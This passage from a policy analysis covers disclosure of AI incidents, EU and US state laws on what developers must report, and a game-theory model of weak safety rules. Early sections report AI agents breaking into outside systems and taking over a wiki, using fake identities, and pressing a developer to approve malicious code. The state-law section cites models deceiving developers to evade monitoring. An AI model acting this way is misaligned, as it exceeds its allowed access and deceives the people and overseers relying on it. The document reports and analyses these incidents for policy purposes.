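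People who deal with agents directly have a similar problem. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models used fake online identities in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and that the institute described "potentially harmful activity directed at real" people. The software developer whom Mythos 5 pressed to approve malicious code might have been more suspicious if they had known that several apparently enthusiastic colleagues were one machine.

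Labels would not have stopped the worst of this. An agent that creates a false identity is unlikely to label itself honestly, and a label that the developer's software adds may disappear once an agent finds its own route to the internet. Some owners would also use labels to shut out agents that people have good reasons to use, such as a blind customer's shopping assistant or a tool that compares prices. But owners who can't identify agents may block anything that looks automated, which can shut out the same customer and some people who aren't using an agent at all. Labels are most useful for the many agents that do ordinary work for people and have no reason to conceal what they are.

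### How disclosure protects people who never read it

Very few of the people affected by AI systems will ever read a system card or an incident report, but they can still benefit when someone else reads one and acts on it. In the clearest example, Anthropic read OpenAI's statement of July 21, started its own search on July 23, and on July 27 told two organisations about break-ins they had missed. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published advice based on the same statement for small businesses, large organisations and government. An IT supplier might act on that advice for a dentist who has never heard of the statement.

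Some disclosures protect third parties even though they are private at first. OpenAI privately told a software company about the flaws its models had exploited in the company's software, and the company could then fix them for all of its customers. OpenAI's statement and later updates (2026) also mention that the models had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of such services directly, so the account holders would have to hear from the services.

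Journalists and researchers can sometimes disclose an incident when the developer has not. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published an account of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. They found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) points out that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The company then promised a disclosure policy and published the first six reports under it within two weeks. It also sent its email to Services Australia within a week of confirming the wiki incident, though the timing may be a coincidence.

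OpenAI explained that it had stayed silent because it considered the wiki a case of misalignment similar to others it had already described. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a company statement that neither OpenAI nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases, particularly when they don't look like ordinary security incidents. This is partly reasonable, since a developer's models constantly misbehave in small ways and nobody would read a report on each. But these agents had written thousands of posts on somebody else's website, and OpenAI could have told the owner without waiting for a standard.

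Public authorities have powers that journalists lack. Fifteen US states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face break-in be preserved, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep logs of an agent's actions, system documentation and information about the tools it used, and give these to investigators on request. Without these records, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an agent caused harm because of its training, malicious instructions or a misunderstanding of an innocent request.

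Buyers can protect strangers as well, for instance by correcting for the weakness that OpenAI disclosed in its child-safety classifier.

All of these routes have gaps, and most of the gaps affect the patient. The researchers could reconstruct the wiki incident because the pages were public, but nobody outside the clinic can search its calls. Buyers have only a limited commercial reason to care about harm to people who aren't their customers. Regulators may receive information that the public doesn't. The Next Web notes that reports under the EU's code of practice go to authorities, and that the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. The authorities are also short of staff. On August 2, the European AI Office gained the power to demand access to advanced models, with an evaluation unit of 36 people, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday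 with a 36-person team*.

Most of these routes also begin with a developer's decision to publish something. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh told SBS News, in *'Literally terrifying'*, that the public was "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI" for information. Hugging Face and the wiki researchers were exceptions, but both had unusual skills and evidence that the company couldn't delete.

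### What data breaches can teach

Many countries already require organisations that lose people's personal data to tell those people, at least when the loss could seriously harm them. California's law, which took effect in 2003, was the first in the United States, and the other states followed over the next 15 years. Because the states passed their laws at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet.

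*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average, based on complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The reduction in total identity theft was smaller still, because many thefts have nothing to do with breaches. The 6% estimate could be too low, because people notified of a breach may be more likely to notice a theft and report it.

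Companies may improve their security to avoid sending data breach notices, and people who receive the notices can protect themselves. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016), a survey of American adults, found that 62% of those who had received a notice accepted an offer of free credit monitoring, while only 11% stopped dealing with the company. People seem to act on a notice when it offers a specific, easy step. They are much less inclined to punish the sender, so an honest notice is probably less risky for a developer than its lawyers think.

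The number of notices is weak evidence of whether the rules work. The Australian National Audit Office cites 1,113 reported breaches in Australia in 2024, up from 893 the year before. Attacks may have increased, or organisations may have become better at detecting and reporting breaches. Counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Breach notices can prompt useful work quickly. In June 2026, hackers broke into Partnered Health, an Australian healthcare company. By July 16, Services Australia had given formal notice, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Notice of a Data Matching Program* (2026), that it would match data on the affected customers. The agent had entered Services Australia's own portal that June, but Services Australia didn't hear about it until September.

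A rule that depends on the loss of personal data would probably not have covered the Medicare incident, because there was no sign that the agent had seen any. It would also not cover the triage patient, who received bad advice from the assistant but lost no data. The developer would often not know which fraud victims to contact. A notification rule works best when an agent has entered an organisation's systems, because the developer can find out whom to contact and the recipient can act on the message.

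Timing also matters more for the patient. A letter about a stolen card number can arrive three weeks late and still prevent fraud, because a criminal may not use the number for months. A patient whom the assistant has wrongly told to wait until next week needs a phone call the same day.

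## What the law requires developers to disclose, and to whom

The laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to report catastrophes to the state and to publish documents about how they try to prevent them. They would not require a developer to make that phone call, or to tell the clinic that someone should make it. The EU goes further by giving the software firm a right to some information about the model, but officials can see far more than the firm can. The clinic and the patient can demand almost nothing from the model's developer.

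### Regulators

The main EU law is the AI Act. Article 53, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results. Developers must give this documentation on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

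A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025). Signatories with the most powerful models send the AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model. They have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, and ten days if somebody has died. A single death can count, so the developer might have to report a death from a missed heart attack once it learned that its model had contributed. But its report would go to officials, not to other clinics that use the model.

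The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

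The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of the most powerful models got additional questions about their extra duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The answers are confidential, so customers will not see them. Customers may still benefit, because a developer that has had to write documentation for the AI Office has less excuse for not having it when a customer asks.

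The three American laws are very similar because New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California. All three cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer below the computing threshold has no duties under these laws, even if its model is widely used in clinics.

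The comparison below uses the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
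| Time to report a critical incident to the state | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened |
| Time to report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Banned | Banned | Banned |
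| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Notice to customers or victims | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, whereas the EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. The American fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

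All three states define an incident in almost the same way, and this definition matters more than the reporting deadlines. An incident occurs if death or injury results from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or from a developer losing control of a model. An incident also occurs if a catastrophic risk materializes, or if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is excluded.

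A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A triage model could miss 1,000 fatal heart attacks without meeting this definition, because the definition doesn't cover bad medical advice.

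Most of the break-ins described in the previous section would probably fall outside it too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, and there was no sign of damage on that scale. The rule on deception might cover some of what OpenAI's agents did inside the company beforehand, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply.

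If the Medicare break-in had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to report it weeks before it emailed Services Australia on September 10. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by August 12, so California's deadline would have fallen on August 27 at the latest, and a 72-hour deadline on August 15. But the report would have gone to an American state office, and the agency with the security hole would have learned of it sooner only if that office passed the report on.

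Regulators may also learn of problems from employees. California and Illinois protect staff who report dangers or violations of these laws, but the main protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who noticed a misleading health score would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

### Downstream developers

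Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act is the most useful provision for the triage firm. It requires the model's developer to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the act. Annex XII, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lists the minimum information required, including the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date and technical instructions. The annex also requires some information about the training data, but no measure of how well the model performs.

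The code of practice turns this into a questionnaire, the *Model Documentation Form*. Each item has boxes showing whether it is for downstream developers, national authorities or the AI Office. Model developers should give downstream developers the items marked for them without waiting for a request, while national authorities have to ask the AI Office for a particular item and explain why they need it.

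| Item in the form | Downstream developers | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, or forbidden ones | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of product the model suits, or doesn't | Yes | Yes |
| How to integrate the model, and the hardware and software it needs | Yes | No |
| Types of training data and where they came from | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes |
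| Size of the model | A range | The AI Office gets a more exact figure |
| How the developer designed the training, and why | No | Yes |
| Subjects, languages and regions the data covers | No | Yes |
| Checks for illegal or unsuitable data | No | Yes |
| Measures against bias in the data | No | Yes |
| Results of safety tests | No | No |

The last row matters most to the firm. None of the items requires developers to disclose test results. The closest items cover the size and characteristics of the data used in testing, and they are for authorities only. From this form, an official could learn that a developer had tested its model on a million medical questions, but not how many the model got right. Developers of the most powerful models have to report evaluation results to the AI Office separately.

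The items that do reach the firm can also contain little detail. A developer may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, in a recommended 200 words, so the firm could receive a list of prohibitions and no statement of what the model is for. For the origin of the training data, the developer ticks boxes such as "web crawling" and "user data". This information would help the firm rule out an obviously unsuitable model but wouldn't help much in choosing between two plausible ones.

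Commercial secrecy may justify keeping the training design from customers, since any rival can become a customer. It is a weaker reason to withhold information about the measures against bias, which the triage firm could use to decide which patients to include in its own tests.

The firm can ask for more. The code's Transparency Chapter commits signatories to give a downstream developer any further information it needs for a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, as far as these matter to its product. Signatories have 14 days to reply, except in exceptional circumstances. The firm could ask how often the model underrates heart attacks in women, and would have a strong case that this limitation is relevant to triage.

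The firm might still not get a number, because the developer may protect its trade secrets and the commitment does not require it to run new tests. "We have not measured this" could be a complete and honest answer. Having that answer in writing would still be useful, because the firm would know that it had to do the test itself and could show later that it had asked. The confidentiality rules that cover the documentation may also prevent the firm from telling the clinic what it learns.

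The deadline binds only companies that signed this chapter. In 2025, Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with Article 53(1)(b), but the article sets no deadline for answering questions.

A developer that releases a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, together with information about its architecture and use, doesn't have to keep the technical documentation or provide the information for downstream developers, unless the model is one of the most powerful. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. The developer must still publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The exemption spares small research groups some paperwork, and anyone can test a model they can download. But downstream developers lose their right to documentation, even though they have to choose and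 test their own safeguards.

If a developer ignores its duties, the firm can complain to the European Commission through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on July 31. The firm has to email a signed form and explain why it counts as a downstream provider, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. It must also set out the facts and the rules it thinks the developer broke. The act gives the firm a right to complain but sets no deadline for an answer, so a firm that has to choose a model this month can't rely on this route. A small firm may also find it awkward to report a supplier it can't easily replace.

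The American state laws contain nothing equivalent. A triage firm in Chicago can read what developers publish, but these laws give it no right to further information.

### Deployers

The clinic can't use Article 53(1)(b), because it didn't build the assistant. Its rights come from the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which the EU has postponed. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of these uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams and robot-assisted surgery. The act's own list also includes triage of emergency patients, which could well cover the assistant.

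Under these rules, the software firm would have to give the clinic instructions that state the assistant's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of patients. The firm would also need a written agreement with the model's developer on the information and technical help the firm needs to comply. These duties would give the clinic much of the information it lacks. The clinic, in turn, would have to tell the firm immediately if it discovered a serious incident.

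The rules for the listed uses have been delayed from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, will start in August 2028. Until then, the clinic's best protection in the EU is probably the law on medical devices. If the assistant counts as a device, the firm would have to report serious incidents and warn its customers about safety faults. That duty falls on the firm, not the model's developer, so it protects the clinic only if the firm learns about the fault.

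In the United States, Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 requiring makers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers information about known risks, data and testing. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions that is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Makers of decision tools will still have to give deployers documentation, including a tool's intended uses and known limitations. For a triage assistant, that duty would fall mainly on the software firm.

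A federal rule on health records is closer to what the clinic needs. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified electronic health record systems have had to give users a standard list of 31 items about any predictive tool they supply with those systems, including what data the maker used, how it tested the tool, and how valid and fair the results were. The rule doesn't require good results, and a records company doesn't have to supply this information for tools that other firms have connected to its system, such as the triage firm's. In December 2025, the US health department proposed to abolish the requirement, so a clinic would need to check whether it still applies before relying on it.

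### Affected people

Since August 2026, people in the EU have had a right to know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This right would cover callers who spoke to the assistant, but the patient in this case speaks to a nurse. Once the high-risk rules start, the clinic may have to tell patients that it uses the assistant, and a patient seriously affected by a decision could demand an explanation of the assistant's part in it.

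Some American states have AI disclosure rules for healthcare. Texas requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. California requires clinics to disclose when generative AI wrote a message about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional read and reviewed the message first. These duties fall on clinics, and knowing that a nurse used an AI assistant doesn't tell a patient how often the assistant makes mistakes.

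None of the three laws on advanced AI requires a developer to notify anyone harmed by its model. When lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, and the police or a public safety agency might then warn people. In other cases, the states keep incident reports confidential and exempt from public records requests. California will publish only anonymous, combined figures in annual reports starting in 2027. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A victim could not tell from combined figures whether a developer had reported their incident.

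These laws don't cancel other duties, so a company that loses people's personal data may still have to notify them under data breach laws. New York could also require more disclosure without passing a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the state office that enforces it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical incident. The office could try to use this power to require notice to victims, though a developer might argue that the legislature did not intend the power to cover that.

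Only state attorneys general can seek fines for the main violations, and the New York and Illinois laws explicitly give private individuals, including victims, no right to sue over a violation.

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act (reproduced in Springlex, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024). But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model developers, and only downstream developers can use the separate channel for those complaints. A patient could complain about how the assistant works, but would have no formal way to complain that the model's developer had withheld information from the firm. After an injury, the patient could sue and try to obtain evidence under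 the EU's new product liability rules.

### The public

A developer covered by the American laws must publish a short report before or when it releases a new model, giving the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. It can put this in a system card. The clinic might find the list of languages useful, since some patients may not speak English. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

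Large developers also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as dangerous capabilities, outside testing and security. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A vague framework might satisfy California more easily than New York, since SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

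The ban on misleading statements has the same narrow focus on catastrophic risk, so even a deliberately false score on a health benchmark would probably not violate these laws.

Illinois also requires an annual audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that this is the first state law to require such audits. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, published reports and misleading statements, and assesses its internal controls. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance by a company whose framework requires very little. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, but the developer may pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law also requires summaries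 of risk assessments to be machine-readable, to make developers' claims about their models easier to verify.

EU law requires a developer to publish a summary of the content it used for training, using an official template. The developer does not have to publish its documentation form, though the code of practice encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of it.

### The first year of SB 53

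Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence. Developers choose their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government checks what they claim. Several contributors to the report now have a closer interest in the outcome. One works for the California office that receives incident reports under the law, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

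By this standard, California has built the first half of the system and little of the second. Singer and colleagues note that risks that were hypothetical before the law passed have since become real, including models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But they list basic choices the state still has to make, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They conclude that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 53's influence on other states is easier to see, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

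The public can't yet judge how well incident reporting works, because the first combined figures are not due until 2027. Even then, a very low number might only reflect the narrow definition of an incident.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised in its own framework, including one on losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is right, OpenAI may have broken the law, because a large developer has to comply with its own framework. A court would have to decide, and only the attorney general can ask it for a fine. The case at least shows that publishing a specific promise lets outsiders check whether the company keeps it.

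It also illustrates a weakness that ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project could notice a missing document because its absence was visible to anyone, but it would have had much more trouble detecting that a published assessment left out the worst result.

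*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists a California law that creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires a developer to have an audit. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on these laws and to recommend, by November 16, whether to require independent verification and the reporting of more kinds of incidents. In 2024, he vetoed a bill that would have required yearly audits, according to Mission Local.

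### Bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, there was no federal equivalent of these state laws, but members of Congress had put forward three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

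The MONITOR Act would also require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for actions by their models that nobody intended. That liability could help an organisation in Hugging Face's position. Most of the Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed.

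Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them after the next Congress meets in January 2027. Any of them would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The table shows what the EU and the three states require for each group. These requirements apply to the company that trained the model, except for the EU's high-risk rules, which mainly bind the makers and users of finished products.

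| Law | Authorities | Downstream developers | Deployers | Affected people | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Documentation on request; for the most powerful models, safety reports and serious incidents | Basic documentation, with more on request; not for most open models | Nothing | Nothing | Summary of training data |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documentation and serious incidents | Information and help from suppliers, under a written agreement | Instructions with accuracy and known risks | Notice of some uses; explanation of some decisions | Basic entry in a database for many systems |
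| California SB 53 | Critical incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Only what is public | Only what is public | Nothing | Safety framework; short report on each model, with catastrophic risks |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical incidents; summaries of risks from internal use; ownership and contacts | Only what is public | Only what is public | Nothing | Safety framework; short report on each model, with catastrophic risks |
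| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 and 2028 | Critical incidents; summaries of risks from internal use; ownership and contacts; redacted audit | Only what is public | Only what is public | Nothing | Safety framework; short report on each model, with catastrophic risks; redacted audit |

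## How minimum safety rules change what developers and deployers do

Most of the laws described above require documents but let developers decide how safe their models should be. A government could also set a minimum level of safety for triage assistants. The software firm would be a natural choice to hold to this rule, because it knows what the assistant is for and sells it to clinics. But the model's developer may also react to the rule, even if the rule doesn't apply to it, and the assistant could end up less safe than it would be without the rule.

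In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory, which studies choices that depend on what others will do, to work out when weak regulation backfires.

### The game

Two companies make one product. The developer builds a general model, and a "domain specialist", such as the triage firm, adapts it for a particular use. In the simplest version, the product's safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the game has five steps:

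1. The government announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the software firm or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer raises safety from 0 to *x*, or drops out.
4. The software firm raises safety from *x* to *y*, or drops out.
5. The companies sell the product and share the revenue. If either has dropped out, both earn nothing.

Each unit of final safety brings in revenue *r*, and the developer's share of it is *s*. The payoffs are:

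Developer: *s* × *r* × *y* − *c* × *x*²

Software firm: (1 − *s*) × *r* × *y* − *k* × (*y* − *x*)²

The numbers *c* and *k* set how expensive safety work is for each company. Cost rises with the square of the safety level, so doubling safety quadruples its cost.

Suppose *r*, *c* and *k* are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The software firm gets half of any revenue it adds, but each further improvement costs it more, so it stops after adding 0.25 to the product's safety. The developer also supplies 0.25, for the same reason. The product reaches a safety of 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

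### How a weak rule lowers safety

Suppose the government sets a floor of 0.49 for the software firm alone. Although the product already reaches 0.50, this floor lowers its safety to 0.49. The firm must now reach 0.49 whatever the developer does, so the developer can supply nothing and still get half of 0.49, or 0.245, at no cost. That is more than the 0.1875 it gets without the floor. The software firm has to do all the work and earns only 0.0049, but it stays because that is still slightly better than dropping out.

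A somewhat lower floor does more damage, because any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the level of the floor. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer's half of the revenue at the floor would be less than the 0.1875 it already earns, so its behavior doesn't change. A cautious government might find that existing products reach 0.50 and set the floor at 0.40, hoping to affect only the least safe ones. In this game, that floor would make the typical product 20% less safe.

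The table applies the formulas to several rules.

| Rule | Developer supplies | Final safety | Developer earns | Software firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Software firm must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Software firm must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Software firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Software firm must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
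| Developer must supply 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.26 |
| Developer must supply 0.50 and software firm must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule for the software firm alone raises safety, but the developer supplies just enough to keep the firm from dropping out and takes all the profit. A rule for the developer alone never lowers safety in this game. A weak rule for the firm still lowers safety if it is combined with a very low minimum for the developer. To prevent this under the 0.49 rule, the government would have to make the developer supply about 0.24, almost as much as it supplied voluntarily.

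Which floors lower safety also depends on how revenue is split. If the developer gets 20%, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 lower safety. If it gets 80%, floors from about 0.30 upwards lower it, because a developer with a large share gains more when somebody else does the work.

Letting the companies renegotiate the revenue split after they hear about the rule does not solve the problem. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, the companies choose the split that gives them the most money in total. Under the 0.49 rule, the developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and supplies half of the safety, but the product still reaches a safety level of only 0.49.

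### Why rules for both companies can help both

With no rule, the companies could agree that the developer will supply 0.50 and the software firm will raise safety to 1. Each would earn 0.25 instead of 0.1875. But the firm moves last, so once the developer had supplied 0.50, the firm could break the agreement, add only 0.25 and earn 0.3125. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than without an agreement. Because the developer expects this, it supplies only 0.25.

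Legal minimum safety levels of 0.50 for the developer and 1 for the software firm make both promises credible, because neither company can break its promise without breaking the law. The product becomes twice as safe, and each company earns a third more and would be willing to pay for such a rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Without a rule, the developer and the software firm invest too little in safety because each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the revenue from it. A low minimum safety requirement for the software firm makes this worse because it guarantees that firm's contribution while leaving the developer free to withdraw its own.

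### How general the results are

The 2025 paper proves two theorems for any costs of this squared form and any split that gives both companies some revenue. The first is that there is always a floor for the software firm alone, set below the safety level the product would have reached without a rule, that makes the product less safe. The second is that there is always a pair of floors that makes the product safer and both companies richer. These floors can be set slightly above what the companies would have chosen, so that final safety rises by twice as much as the developer's contribution.

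*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) extends both theorems to companies that also invest in performance, such as how well a model summarises medical notes. The first theorem holds as long as safety work doesn't make performance work much more expensive. Both companies would then invest in safety and performance without a rule. If they would have invested nothing in safety, a rule couldn't make the product less safe. The second theorem also requires that the two kinds of work don't make each other much cheaper, because if they did, the companies might do enough of both anyway.

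(Readers who check the first theorem should know that its formula seems to contain a slip. It sets the harmful floor just below the developer's own contribution, which would be 0.25 in the example and would have no effect. The proof in Laufer and colleagues' June 2025 version uses a floor close to the final level of safety, 0.50.)

The theorems show that some floors are harmful, but not that governments are likely to choose them. In one set of simulations, Laufer and colleagues solved almost 50,000 games with different floors and splits. Only a narrow range of rules lowered safety, and the effects were modest, while a wider range made both companies better off. They warn against reading the results as observations about current policy.

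They also note that very few AI safety rules have observable effects yet, so they compare the game with other industries. Amazon hires outside companies to deliver parcels, sets demanding terms for them, and denies liability when their drivers are in fatal crashes. This resembles the game because the company with the most influence over the work can leave its partners to meet the safety rules. Their other comparison is with online services in the 1990s, when US courts held Prodigy liable for a user's post because it moderated its content, while CompuServe escaped liability because it did not. This comparison is weaker because the law punished Prodigy for making an effort, which is different from leaving the effort to somebody else.

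The EU's rules for high-risk uses will have some of the features that cause problems in the game. From December 2027, the software firm will have to meet accuracy requirements, while most model developers will mainly have to provide documentation. But that documentation could also help the firm notice when a developer has cut back on safety. The game doesn't include this benefit, because in it the firm can always tell when a developer has cut back.

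### If buyers cannot see safety

In the game, a safer product always brings in more money. For this to hold in practice, a clinic would have to recognise that one assistant was safer than another and pay more for it. Earlier sections gave many reasons to doubt that clinics would do so, including patchy voluntary disclosure and tests that nobody outside the developer can repeat.

The effect of a safety floor depends on whether buyers can observe safety. The following extension is not in the paper. Suppose clinics can't see any difference in safety, so they pay the same for a careful product as for a careless one. Neither company then gains by investing, and safety without a rule is zero. A floor of 0.49 for the software firm, which lowered safety when buyers could see everything, would now raise it from 0 to 0.49, provided that clinics knew about the rule and trusted the government to enforce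 it.

Real clinics are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the price reflects only half of any change in a product's actual safety, and otherwise depends on how safe buyers expect such products to be. Without a rule, each company supplies 0.125 and safety is 0.25. Only floors between about 0.19 and 0.25 make things worse, and a floor of 0.49 nearly doubles safety. This argument against a floor for the software firm is therefore weaker when buyers can see less. But the developer still contributes nothing under the 0.49 floor, so the rule remains unfair to the firm.

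A developer might still make a safe model to protect its reputation, even if customers learn about its quality only after they buy, but only if a good reputation lets it charge more. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, shows that price competition for customers can eliminate the extra profit that makes high quality worthwhile. Kranton argues that industry associations may be important in such markets because they can set standards and punish members who break them. An association of AI developers could try this, but it would have little power over a developer that didn't join.

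### Enforcement, rivals and strangers

The game also assumes that companies obey the rules. Suppose the developer expects strict enforcement of the 0.49 floor and supplies no safety, but the software firm knows that inspectors rarely visit. If the firm obeys, it earns 0.0049. If it adds only 0.25, the amount that earns it the most before any penalty, it earns 0.0625 minus the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. The firm will break the rule if the expected penalty is below about 0.058, and safety will then be 0.25, half its level without the rule.

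The stricter pair of rules gives the developer a stronger incentive to break its own rule. If the software firm raises safety to 1 as required, the developer could cut its own contribution from 0.50 to 0.29 and earn 0.41 instead of 0.25. Deterring it would require an expected penalty of about 0.16, or 16% of the product's revenue. That percentage is only illustrative, but the fines in the American state laws are much smaller.

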